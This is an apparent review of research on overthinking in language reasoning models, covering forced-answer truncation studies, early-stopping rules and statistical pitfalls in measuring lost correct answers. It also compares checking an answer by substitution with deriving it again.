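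4. The researcher adds a text that ends the reasoning and opens the answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer line.
5. The model fills in the answer, and the researcher compares it with the answer key.
6. The researcher restores one more piece and repeats the last two steps until the trace is complete.

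The result is a curve like the last column of the coat table. Each point comes from the same question and the same reasoning, so only the stopping point changes. If a researcher compared short traces with long ones instead, the long ones would look worse because hard questions take longer.

The method takes a lot of compute. Guan and colleagues collected 92,448 traces, cut each one about every 256 tokens and forced 16 answers at each cut, for a total of more than 30 million forced answers.

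### Harmless and harmful overthinking

Caldarella and colleagues find the earliest point at which cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer produces a correct one. If the final answer is also correct, the rest of the trace is verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer correct. If the final answer is wrong, the model has lost a correct answer, which they call harmful overthinking. The harm rate is the share of all questions on which harmful overthinking occurs.

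The first tests covered five small open models that answer questions about images, on six benchmarks. The harm rate was lowest on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, where it ranged from 3.9% to 7.8%. It was highest on competition mathematics problems with pictures, where it reached 23.3% for one model, R1-VL. Two text-only models gave similar results.

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | First correct cut | Harm rate |
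|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so its rates are rough. The harm rate always equals the difference between the two columns before it, because "first correct cut" gives the model credit if any of its forced answers was right. This standard is generous, since independent random guesses at 20 cuts on a four-option question would include at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time.

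Caldarella and colleagues answer this by comparing question formats. If lucky guesses produced most of the harm, it should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy, but it was less common there. Among the questions that a model had solved at some cut, it ended with a wrong answer on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones. This is a good argument against luck as the whole explanation. But the comparison pools several benchmarks, so the free-form questions may also have been harder, and harder questions give a model more opportunities to change its answer.

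A language model then classified the errors in 4,842 harmful traces. Most were misreadings of the picture or logical errors, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly concluded that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five.

If the harm came from writing too much, shorter traces should reduce it. Caldarella and colleagues tried an early-stopping rule that ends the trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive cuts.

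| Rule | Accuracy | Average pieces in the trace | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 equal answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 equal answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule shortened the traces by half or more but recovered none of the lost accuracy, which is enough to show that it saves tokens without preventing harm. The rise in the harm rate is harder to interpret. Accuracy plus harm should equal the share of questions with a correct answer at some cut, and shortening the traces can't raise that share. Yet the sum is 76.6% without early stopping and 82.7% with the five-answer rule, so the team must have sampled or averaged the runs differently.

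DualMind-VLM was trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, and VL-Rethinker was trained to reflect. Their accuracy was almost equal, but DualMind-VLM wrote about half as much. It also lost fewer correct answers, with a harm rate of 8.6% against 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, though this difference was proportionally much smaller than the difference in length.

### How much comes after the peak

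Forcing a single answer at each cut gives little evidence of how firmly the model has settled on it. Guan and colleagues force 16 answers at each cut and find the earliest cut with the highest share correct. They report the fraction of thinking tokens after this peak and the drop in accuracy from the peak to the full trace. For the coat problem, these are 40% and 6 percentage points.

In one study, six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered 963 questions, with 16 traces per question. On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 points below the peak. Most steps late in a trace left accuracy unchanged.

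| Benchmark | Tokens after the peak | Loss from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 (mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

The benchmark with the most waste had the least harm. Over all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between waste and harm was −0.33, so the number of surplus tokens a model generates poorly predicts how often it abandons correct answers. Waste also varied by about 20 points, and harm by about 10, between traces of the same model on the same question.

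Part of this weak link comes from how the measure handles flat curves. When every cut ties for the highest share, the measure places the peak at the first cut, before any reasoning. A question the model gets right at every cut therefore scores 100% for waste and zero for harm, and MATH-500 probably has many of these. But a question the model never gets right scores the same, although there was no correct answer to stop at. Some of the 64.3% is therefore reasoning that never reached a correct answer, which most people wouldn't call overthinking.

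The loss was largest on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice benchmark, and smallest on the two free-form mathematics benchmarks. Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, which is the reverse of what Caldarella and colleagues found for question formats.

Guan and colleagues also calculated how much the best possible stopping rule could gain. They did this for three kinds of rule, choosing the stopping points for each with full knowledge of the measurements.

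| Kind of rule | What it chooses | Highest accuracy | Tokens needed to match full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Whether to reason at all on a question | 73% | 71% |
| Fixed budget | One token cap per question | 76% | 35% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 81% | 14% |

Full traces scored 72.3%. The order of the three ceilings follows logically, since a fixed budget can copy any routing decision and an early exit can copy any fixed budget, so the finding is the size of the gaps between them. Deciding in advance whether to reason could add less than one percentage point of accuracy at most, while choosing the right moment to stop each trace could add almost nine.

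The team released the data as OTBench, a benchmark that compares practical stopping rules with these ceilings. They tested one published rule of each kind, and all three fell short of their ceilings. OTBench counts only the thinking tokens that a rule keeps, and leaves out the computation used to decide when to stop.

### Stopping without the answer key

These ceilings use the answer key to choose the best stopping point, so nobody could run a model this way in practice, as both teams acknowledge. Caldarella and colleagues present the first correct cut as a measure of what a model loses, and Guan and colleagues call their ceilings references for comparison. The losses are avoidable only if a rule can find good stopping points without the key.

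*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that stopping early raises accuracy only if the current answer is more likely to be right than the answer the model would end with, so a stopping rule has to compare the two. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and 25% in the other. The model should stop in the first and continue in the second. A detector that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives both traces the same score, however accurate it is.

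Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of published stopping rules on the traces of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 21 on those of a model with 7 billion. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even a perfect rule with access to the answer key would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. These tests all used MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues also found a loss of only 1.8 points. The two studies therefore agree on MATH-500, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the science and programming questions, where the losses were larger.

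*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten stopping methods on five open models and counted the tokens spent on deciding when to stop. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning, and would have scored 89.4% if someone with the answer key had picked the best of several reasoning budgets for each question. The two methods that best balanced accuracy against token use both scored 77.3%. A more aggressive method scored 60.1% because of underthinking, which means stopping before the model has reached the answer.

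There are exceptions. On tests of factual accuracy, one of the five models scored 54.0% with full reasoning and 56.5% with an early-stopping method called DEER. Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain on difficult date arithmetic with a rule that ends the reasoning trace after two checks in a row confirm the same answer. The rule raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 53% to 62% and halved its output length. This model tends to explore many different answers and often passes over a correct one, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the Explorer.

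But the same rule lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 84% to 69%. That model follows a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call Late Landing, in which it works through wrong answers towards the right one and then checks it repeatedly. Waiting for three confirmations brought its accuracy back to 80%. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rule to each model on the same task they tested it on, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the steps. So some of the harm can be avoided without an answer key, at least for one model on one task, but nobody has a rule that works for models in general.

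### Luck at the peak

Picking the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the peak. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right at each of 20 cuts, so that further reasoning neither helps nor harms. With 16 forced answers per cut, the best cut will average about 73% correct by luck alone, while the last will average 50%. A researcher would report a loss of 23 points and attribute more than half of the trace to overthinking. The effect is strongest on questions where the model wavers and almost disappears where it is nearly always right, which is another reason to expect large losses on GPQA and small ones on MATH-500.

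Guan and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the number of answers by discarding some of them.

| Forced answers per cut | Tokens after the peak | Loss from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.1 points |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

Both figures were still falling at 16 answers, and the team doesn't claim to have reached the true values. The losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, which is how errors of this kind often shrink. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about seven points. This rough extrapolation suggests that luck in the forced answers accounts for less than half of the nine points.

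The ceiling for fixed budgets supports this. Each token cap applies to all 16 traces of a question, so its accuracy is an average of 256 answers and is much less affected by luck. The ceiling is still nearly 4 points above the accuracy of full traces. Nguyen and colleagues tested for noise more directly. They forced eight answers at randomly chosen cuts, fitted the best curve that never falls, and checked whether the observed drops from it were larger than chance would produce. They report that correctness can decrease by more than their noise model predicts.

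A subtler problem remains even with more forced answers. A trace's accuracy can be higher partway through than at the end, even though continuing was never expected to lower it. Similarly, in a fair game, the most money a gambler holds during the evening is usually more than they take home, yet no rule for when to leave would raise their average winnings.

A fairer test chooses the point in the trace before looking at the outcome. Zhou and colleagues took every trace from their 1.5-billion-parameter model that had a correct forced answer at a checkpoint in its first 2,048 tokens, whatever happened later. They then sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 checkpoints this gave them. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 5.2. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

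Harmful overthinking therefore occurs in this model, but it is uncommon and concentrated in a few problems. In a separate set of 2,936 traces, ten of the 367 problems produced 40% of the cases. The measured rate also rises when traces are cut at more points to force an answer. On 240 traces, the team found five losses when it forced an answer every 512 tokens and seven when it did so every 256. Caldarella and colleagues cut at every line break, which probably explains part of their higher rates.

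Zhou and colleagues find a similar flaw in charts that show accuracy falling as traces get longer. Suppose four traces are running and three have the correct answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among those still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going gained 8.5 points, but the departure of finished traces lowered accuracy by 16.8. Caldarella and colleagues report that about 100 steps after a model's first correct cut, the chance that it is still correct falls to about 20%. Few traces run that long, and those that do probably come from the hardest questions, so the same effect may account for much of this fall.

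### Right answers without good grounds

A correct forced answer doesn't show that the model had good reason to rely on it. At 0 tokens, the coat model is right in 9 of 16 tries without having calculated anything. It would be odd to call the reasoning that follows overthinking because one of those guesses was right. A person who guesses an answer and then works it out hasn't wasted effort, and the same may be true of rechecks that only confirm a result.

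Some evidence supports this objection. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model judge whether the shortened reasoning justified the answer, and some correct answers from early stopping had weaker support than those from full traces. Some models also continued reasoning in their reply after their reasoning was cut short, so early stopping saved less than it appeared to.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the answer a model gives when forced to reply partway through a trace can differ from the one it would reach by continuing. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to reply immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false hint. A low point in the curve of forced answers can therefore reflect a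 temporary error that later reasoning corrects.

Caldarella and colleagues varied the random seed, the sentence that ends the reasoning and the model that reads off the answer. The questions kept much the same order when ranked by how early a cut in the reasoning first gave a correct answer. The measure is therefore repeatable and unlikely to reflect pure chance. But a model can be right early for a bad reason that repeats, such as the question looking familiar, and these checks don't rule that out.

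The objection matters less for measuring harm than for measuring waste. A user who receives a wrong final answer is worse off whether or not the model had good grounds for the correct answer it dropped. But the objection does mean that the number of tokens after the first correct answer is an upper limit on how many the model could safely have left out.

### What is known about the strongest models

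The studies that cut reasoning traces short used open models, most of them small. Zhou and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters. The newest, Qwen3.5-2B, reached a correct answer early and then lost it in 1.9% of traces, compared with 2% to 4% for the others, but the margins of error overlap.

Outside researchers can't repeat the test on closed models that return only summaries of their reasoning, because they can't restart a model from the middle of a summary. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Outside researchers can compare two effort settings, but that changes the whole trace, not only where it ends.

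*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) comes closest to testing current models for overthinking. It gave six of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, spatial questions about pictures and asked them either to answer directly or to write out their working first. On the harder questions, writing out the working never significantly reduced a model's ability to tell the correct answer from the wrong one, and it improved GPT-6 Astra's. But even when asked for a direct answer, the models used hidden reasoning on 52% to 100% of calls. The finding therefore applies only to the visible working, and the experiment leaves open whether the hidden reasoning ran past the answer.

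*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) left GPT-5.5 out of its tests partly because the model often used its entire output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. This isn't evidence of overthinking, since the model may never have found an answer. The drift away from good answers that McFadyen and colleagues saw on HealthBench is better evidence of harm in closed models, though it happened between separate submissions, not within one trace.

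## Checking an answer and deriving it again

When a reasoning trace continues after an answer, the model is often testing that answer. It may quickly check whether the answer meets the conditions in the question, or it may solve the problem again from the start and compare the results. Two equally accurate models can differ in which they do, and the choice affects both how much computation an answer takes and how much reason there is to believe it.

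### One equation, two tests

Suppose a question asks for the largest solution of

*x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0

and a model has arrived at 3. The quick check is to put 3 into the equation, which gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. This takes one line and proves that 3 is a solution. It doesn't prove that 3 is the largest or the only one, because 2 also passes: 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0. A model that had wrongly answered 2 would get the same reassurance from the same check.

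To derive the answer again, the model could try small numbers until it finds that 1 is a solution, divide the equation by *x* − 1 to get *x*² − 5*x* + 6, and factor that into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). The solutions are 1, 2 and 3, so 3 is the largest. If the model found its first answer this way, repeating the steps may repeat an earlier mistake. For an independent derivation, it could substitute *y* + 2 for *x*. The equation becomes *y*³ − *y* = 0, so *y* is −1, 0 or 1, and *x* is again 1, 2 or 3.

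A model that checked its answer by substitution and a model that solved the equation twice would both answer 3 and get the same mark, even though the first used less computation and established less.

A quick check can be conclusive, though. If the question asks for all the solutions of a cubic equation, three substitutions are enough to prove that "1, 2 and 3" is right, because a cubic can't have more than three solutions. Other questions allow no quick check. If the model answers that 47 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, it has no equation to substitute 47 into, so it has to count again.

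Some designers of verification systems enforce the distinction between checking an answer and deriving it again. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a grading prompt that instructs a model to inspect a solution step by step, for instance by substituting proposed roots and checking edge cases, and forbids it from writing a new full solution.

### How often a recheck changes anything

Researchers who label traces usually sort rechecks by their outcome. A recheck is confirmatory if the result stays the same, and corrective if the model finds and fixes an error.

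Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and a program compared each candidate with the answer key. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked candidates and judged 94% of them correct. The team treated the text between one candidate and the next as a "reflection".

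Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, as in the studies of overthinking.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also studied rechecks of intermediate results. They took traces from four open models on four mathematics benchmarks, split them into steps, and had GPT-5 label a step as reflective only if it explicitly commented on the model's own reasoning. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace. GPT-5 then sorted them into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. About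 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

Neither labelling scheme separates checking an answer by substitution from solving the problem again. Kang and colleagues count both as reflections if they end in a candidate answer. Under Long and colleagues' scheme, a re-derivation by a new method could count as a rethink and so fall outside the 85–95%. Chen and colleagues came closer to the distinction by grouping repeated solutions to 2 plus 3 by method.

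A high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the checks are bad, either. If 90% of a model's results are right, a flawless check run once on each result would confirm 90% of them. Kang and colleagues also count a reflection as confirmatory when the model arrives at the same wrong answer again, so some confirmations are failures. To judge a check, we need to know the share of wrong results it corrects and the share of right results it makes wrong.

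Removing rechecks gives better evidence of waste than counting them. Long and colleagues built a store of past rechecks that GPT-5 had labelled as necessary or unnecessary. When a small detector detects the start of a recheck, their system looks up similar cases. If most of those were unnecessary, it inserts a short text that steers the model to the next step. The system used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary, at least on these mathematics problems.

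Rechecks may still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, with the same total number of tokens in each training set. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces expose a model to several routes to the same answer.

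### Checks that repeat the mistake

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labelled traces in more detail, with 17 categories of step. Experts labelled 9,841 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled another 267,693, following instructions the team had refined by comparing Gemini's labels with the experts'. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.81 overall but 0.59 when every category counted equally, so the labels for rare kinds of reflection are less dependable.

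The team also compared answers before and after the checking phase that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often add once they have an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little, so they took as much work as deriving the answer again but did not test it independently. Self-monitoring was more effective in MiniMax-M2, a newer model.

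A better prompt can help a model correct its wrong answers. The researchers took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut each trace just after that answer. They then asked the model to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, and gave it examples. The model corrected 43 of the 62. But all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same prompt would spoil. The model might also have corrected some of the 43 on a fresh attempt without the new prompt.

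In theory, finding the cause of an error should help. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) treats reasoning as a path through a branching tree of steps. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths. Learning that one complete path is wrong rules out only that path, while learning that its first step was wrong rules out about half a million. In the paper's idealized model, if reflection finds only errors in the second half of a path, the chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for the first thousand or so attempts.

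A quick check often shows that an answer is wrong without showing where the mistake occurred. For example, putting 4 into the cubic gives 6 instead of 0, so 4 is wrong. In traces from a small DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, Wolf and colleagues found that most self-corrections hardly changed the model's chance of success, though some lowered it and a few raised it a great deal.

### Four patterns of behaviour

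Traces can also differ in how much new reasoning they contain. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on artificial logic problems with a known number of inference layers. Going from "Rex is a dog" and "All dogs are vertebrates" to "Rex is a vertebrate" is one layer, and the hardest problems needed 11. A language model extracted the statements from each response, and fixed rules determined whether each statement was correct and how many layers of inference it required. On 1,000 samples labelled by people, the extraction scored 94.3% on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

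The team then grouped the models by depth and cost on the hardest problems. In the table, redundancy measures repetition, and exploration measures how many different correct statements the model derived. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pattern | Example | Depth reached | Tokens | Redundancy | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Wanderer | Qwen3-235B-thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
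| Effective Solver | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.3 | 3,500 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Hollow Mimic | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 4.8 | 6,000 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Lazy Guesser | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.9 | 700 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

Qwen3-235B-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost the same depth, but Qwen used nearly five times as many tokens. Some of its extra text was repetition, and some was a wider search that derived more statements. The Hollow Mimic wrote more than Claude but reached less than half the depth. Its text included planning and reflection, but these rarely produced anything new.

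Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the patterns are fuzzy. They set the number of clusters to four, and Qwen3-235B-thinking is the only model in the Deep Wanderer group. Depth also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Claude got only 62% of the hardest problems right. If the Claude text they analyzed was Anthropic's summary of its thinking, the summarizing could explain some of the low redundancy. The study is good evidence that models with similar results can work differently, but it doesn't show which models check an answer by substituting it back into the problem and which solve the problem again.

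### When a recheck pays

The value of a recheck depends on how accurate the model already is. If *a* is the accuracy before the recheck, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *s* the share of right answers it spoils, then

accuracy after = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, a check that fixes 60% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones will fix 6 and spoil 4.5, raising accuracy to 91.5%. A check that changes fewer answers, fixing 5% of the wrong ones and spoiling 1% of the right ones, will fix 0.5 and spoil 0.9, lowering accuracy to 89.6%.

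| Accuracy before | After a check that fixes 60% and spoils 5% | After a check that fixes 5% and spoils 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 99% | 94.7% | 98.1% |

A recheck raises accuracy only if *f* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy before the check, *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. The ratio *f* / *s* has to be above 1 at 50% accuracy, above 9 at 90%, and above 99 at 99%. A check that helps one model can therefore lower the accuracy of a more accurate one.

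The gain in accuracy also has to justify the expense. If the check that raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5% costs one cent per problem, each additional right answer costs about 67 cents.

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured both effects for a small model, Qwen3-4B. After each first attempt, the model had to check its answer at least twice and change it only if the checks failed. It could check by substitution or by solving the problem again by an independent route, so the results combine the two strategies. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and the number of spoiled answers that the team reports.

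| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.0% | 75.5% | 46% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76.5% | 72.3% | 7.5% | 7.8% |

Checking looks very valuable on MATH-500 partly because many first attempts hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, so fixing an error often just meant finishing the solution. On GSM8K, Dip and colleagues separate the attempts that ran out of tokens from those that finished. Checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 that ran out and lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that finished.

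Allowing a longer first attempt also used fewer tokens than checking every answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no recheck, the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500 and used 5,124 tokens per problem. Checking every answer used 8,125 tokens per problem and scored 75.5%. Dip and colleagues also trained a small classifier to select attempts that checking was likely to rescue. It sent about half of the MATH-500 attempts for checking, which halved the number of spoiled answers. Accuracy was 76.3%, but this method still used 7,104 tokens per problem.

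A very small budget may leave no tokens for anything except the answer. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports under 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 tokens. They counted an input token as about a sixth of an output token, to match their prices. One system looked up evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned what to look up before answering, and a program then checked the answer's sources, arithmetic and units without seeing the correct figure.

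| Budget in tokens | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, the plan used up the budget and left no room for an answer. From 1,500 tokens upwards, planning and checking stayed 3 to 5 points ahead. The lead at 1,500 tokens probably came from planning alone, because the system could write only one answer at that budget and could not repair it if the program rejected it. Repairs became possible at 3,000 tokens, but the lead stayed in the same range, so the study contains little evidence that checking added much. The budget at which planning starts to help would also change with longer prompts or another model.

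### Why a token count can't identify the strategy

If a model writes 1,000 tokens after its first answer, they may contain one substitution surrounded by commentary or a complete second solution in terse notation, so a check can easily be longer than a derivation. Length depends only loosely on method. In an example from *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025), GPT-4o mini wrote 148 tokens of working for a problem about marbles that needs only 35.

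Very low token counts are more informative, because a model can't fit a second solution of a hard problem into 20 tokens. To interpret a longer check, a tester needs to know how many tokens the same model takes to solve the same problem.

### The candidate-answer test

An experiment could make this comparison by giving the model an answer to judge:

1. The model solves each problem from scratch, and the tester records its tokens and its accuracy.
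2. In a new session, the model gets the problem with a correct candidate answer and says only whether the candidate is right.
3. The tester repeats this with a wrong candidate that fails an obvious check.
4. The tester repeats it with a wrong candidate that passes the obvious check but doesn't answer the question.

The evaluator must not tell the model which kind of candidate it has. The model should also give only a verdict, because if it also supplied the right answer, its token count would include solving as well as checking. Here are results for two invented models, H and J, on many problems like the one about the largest solution of the cubic.

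| What the model gets | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 2,000 tokens, 95% right | 2,000 tokens, 95% right |
| A correct candidate, such as 3 | 200 tokens, accepts 98% | 2,100 tokens, accepts 95% |
| A candidate that isn't a solution, such as 4 | 200 tokens, accepts 1% | 2,100 tokens, accepts 2% |
| A smaller solution, such as 2 | 200 tokens, accepts 90% | 2,100 tokens, accepts 2% |

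H evidently substitutes the candidate answer into the problem, while J solves the problem again. H's low token count suggests a quick check, and its failure on candidates like 2 shows what that check misses. The test requires only verdicts and token counts, so outside researchers could run it on models whose reasoning traces are hidden. One weakness is that a model may treat someone else's answer differently from its own.

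### Experiments that come close

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, put a candidate answer in the prompt and asked the model to verify it before solving the problem. The candidate was usually arbitrary, such as "1" for every mathematics problem. Accuracy improved across eight models without built-in reasoning, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, even though the candidate was nearly always wrong. Wu and Yao argue that testing a wrong answer forces the model to write out a condition it might otherwise have overlooked.

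| Benchmark | Tokens for solving alone | Tokens for verifying, then solving | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 366 | 534 | 46% |
| MATH-500 | 808 | 1,110 | 37% |
| GPQA Diamond | 739 | 902 | 22% |

The increase suggests that testing a poor candidate answer takes these models fewer than half as many tokens as solving the problem. The increase isn't an exact measure of the tokens spent on testing, because the test may have shortened the solution that followed. Reasoning models used hardly any extra tokens, perhaps because the early test kept them from following dead ends.

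Supplying the correct answer as the candidate raised accuracy considerably. Wu and Yao take this as a sign that verifying is easier for models than solving, but a model that copied the candidate would also improve. To rule out copying, a tester would need to know how often the model accepts equally plausible wrong answers.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how often models reject right solutions and accept wrong ones. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems, with four right and four wrong solutions per problem where possible. The models recognized right solutions more reliably on easy problems. They caught fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, so checking may get harder as the models under test improve.

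However, a model told to verify an answer may derive it again instead of doing a quick check. In some cases where a verifier had rejected a correct solution, the team found that it had tried to solve the problem itself and made a mistake.

There is little direct evidence for the test. These studies cover parts of it, but neither used wrong candidates chosen to pass an obvious check, which would best separate the two strategies. Most of the models in both studies don't reason at length, so the results are weak evidence of how today's reasoning models test an answer.

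### The case for an independent derivation

A second derivation is valuable because two separate methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Suppose two independent derivations are each right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They agree on the right answer in 81% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.1%, so an answer they agree on is right 99.9% of the time. But if the second derivation repeats the first one's mistake half the time, they agree on a wrong answer in 5% of cases. An answer they agree on is then right only about 94% of the time, slightly better than the 90% for a single derivation.

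In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks and estimated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept producing solutions until a verifier accepted one. Models gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from a verifier in a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution when it was their own or came from a closely related model.

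One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

Deriving an answer again also makes the verifier solve the problem itself. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. The paper suggested that verifiers may often rely on coarse signs of a good solution instead of checking it thoroughly. In *Soft Reasoning* (2025), a model judged candidates more accurately by producing its own solution and accepting the candidates that matched it than by simply classifying them.

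### The case for quick checks

On many problems, recognizing a right answer takes much less work than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that a solver has to discover a whole chain of valid steps, while a verifier only has to test the chain it is given. For example, multiplying two primes is far easier than finding them from their product, and it is enough to confirm the factorization. Factoring the number again would take more computation without making the answer more certain.

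Quick checks can also cost less than solving a problem repeatedly. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a small model trained as a verifier judged two solutions from Qwen3-32B, and more solutions were generated only if it rejected both. On AIME 2025, this method reached 77% accuracy with three-quarters of the tokens used by a majority vote over repeated solutions. Because the verifier was specially trained, a model that quickly checks its own work may not do as well.

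A short calculation also leaves less room for new mistakes. A model that does the arithmetic correctly will never reject a true solution of the cubic, but it may abandon one after making a mistake in a second derivation. This matters most for accurate models, because most of the answers they check are already right.

The choice therefore depends on whether the quick check covers the whole question. For the largest solution of the cubic, a model could start by substituting its answer into the equation, which takes one line and would reveal an error if the substitution failed. If 3 passes, the model still has to show that no larger solution exists, and the route through *y* + 2 does that without relying on the original steps.

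## Shorter reasoning and faster reasoning

A model can write fewer tokens because it stops sooner, as when it gives up halfway, or because it makes more progress per token, as when it replaces a second derivation with a quick check. Both lower the cost of running the model, but only making more progress per token makes the reasoning faster.

### Runs cut at the same point

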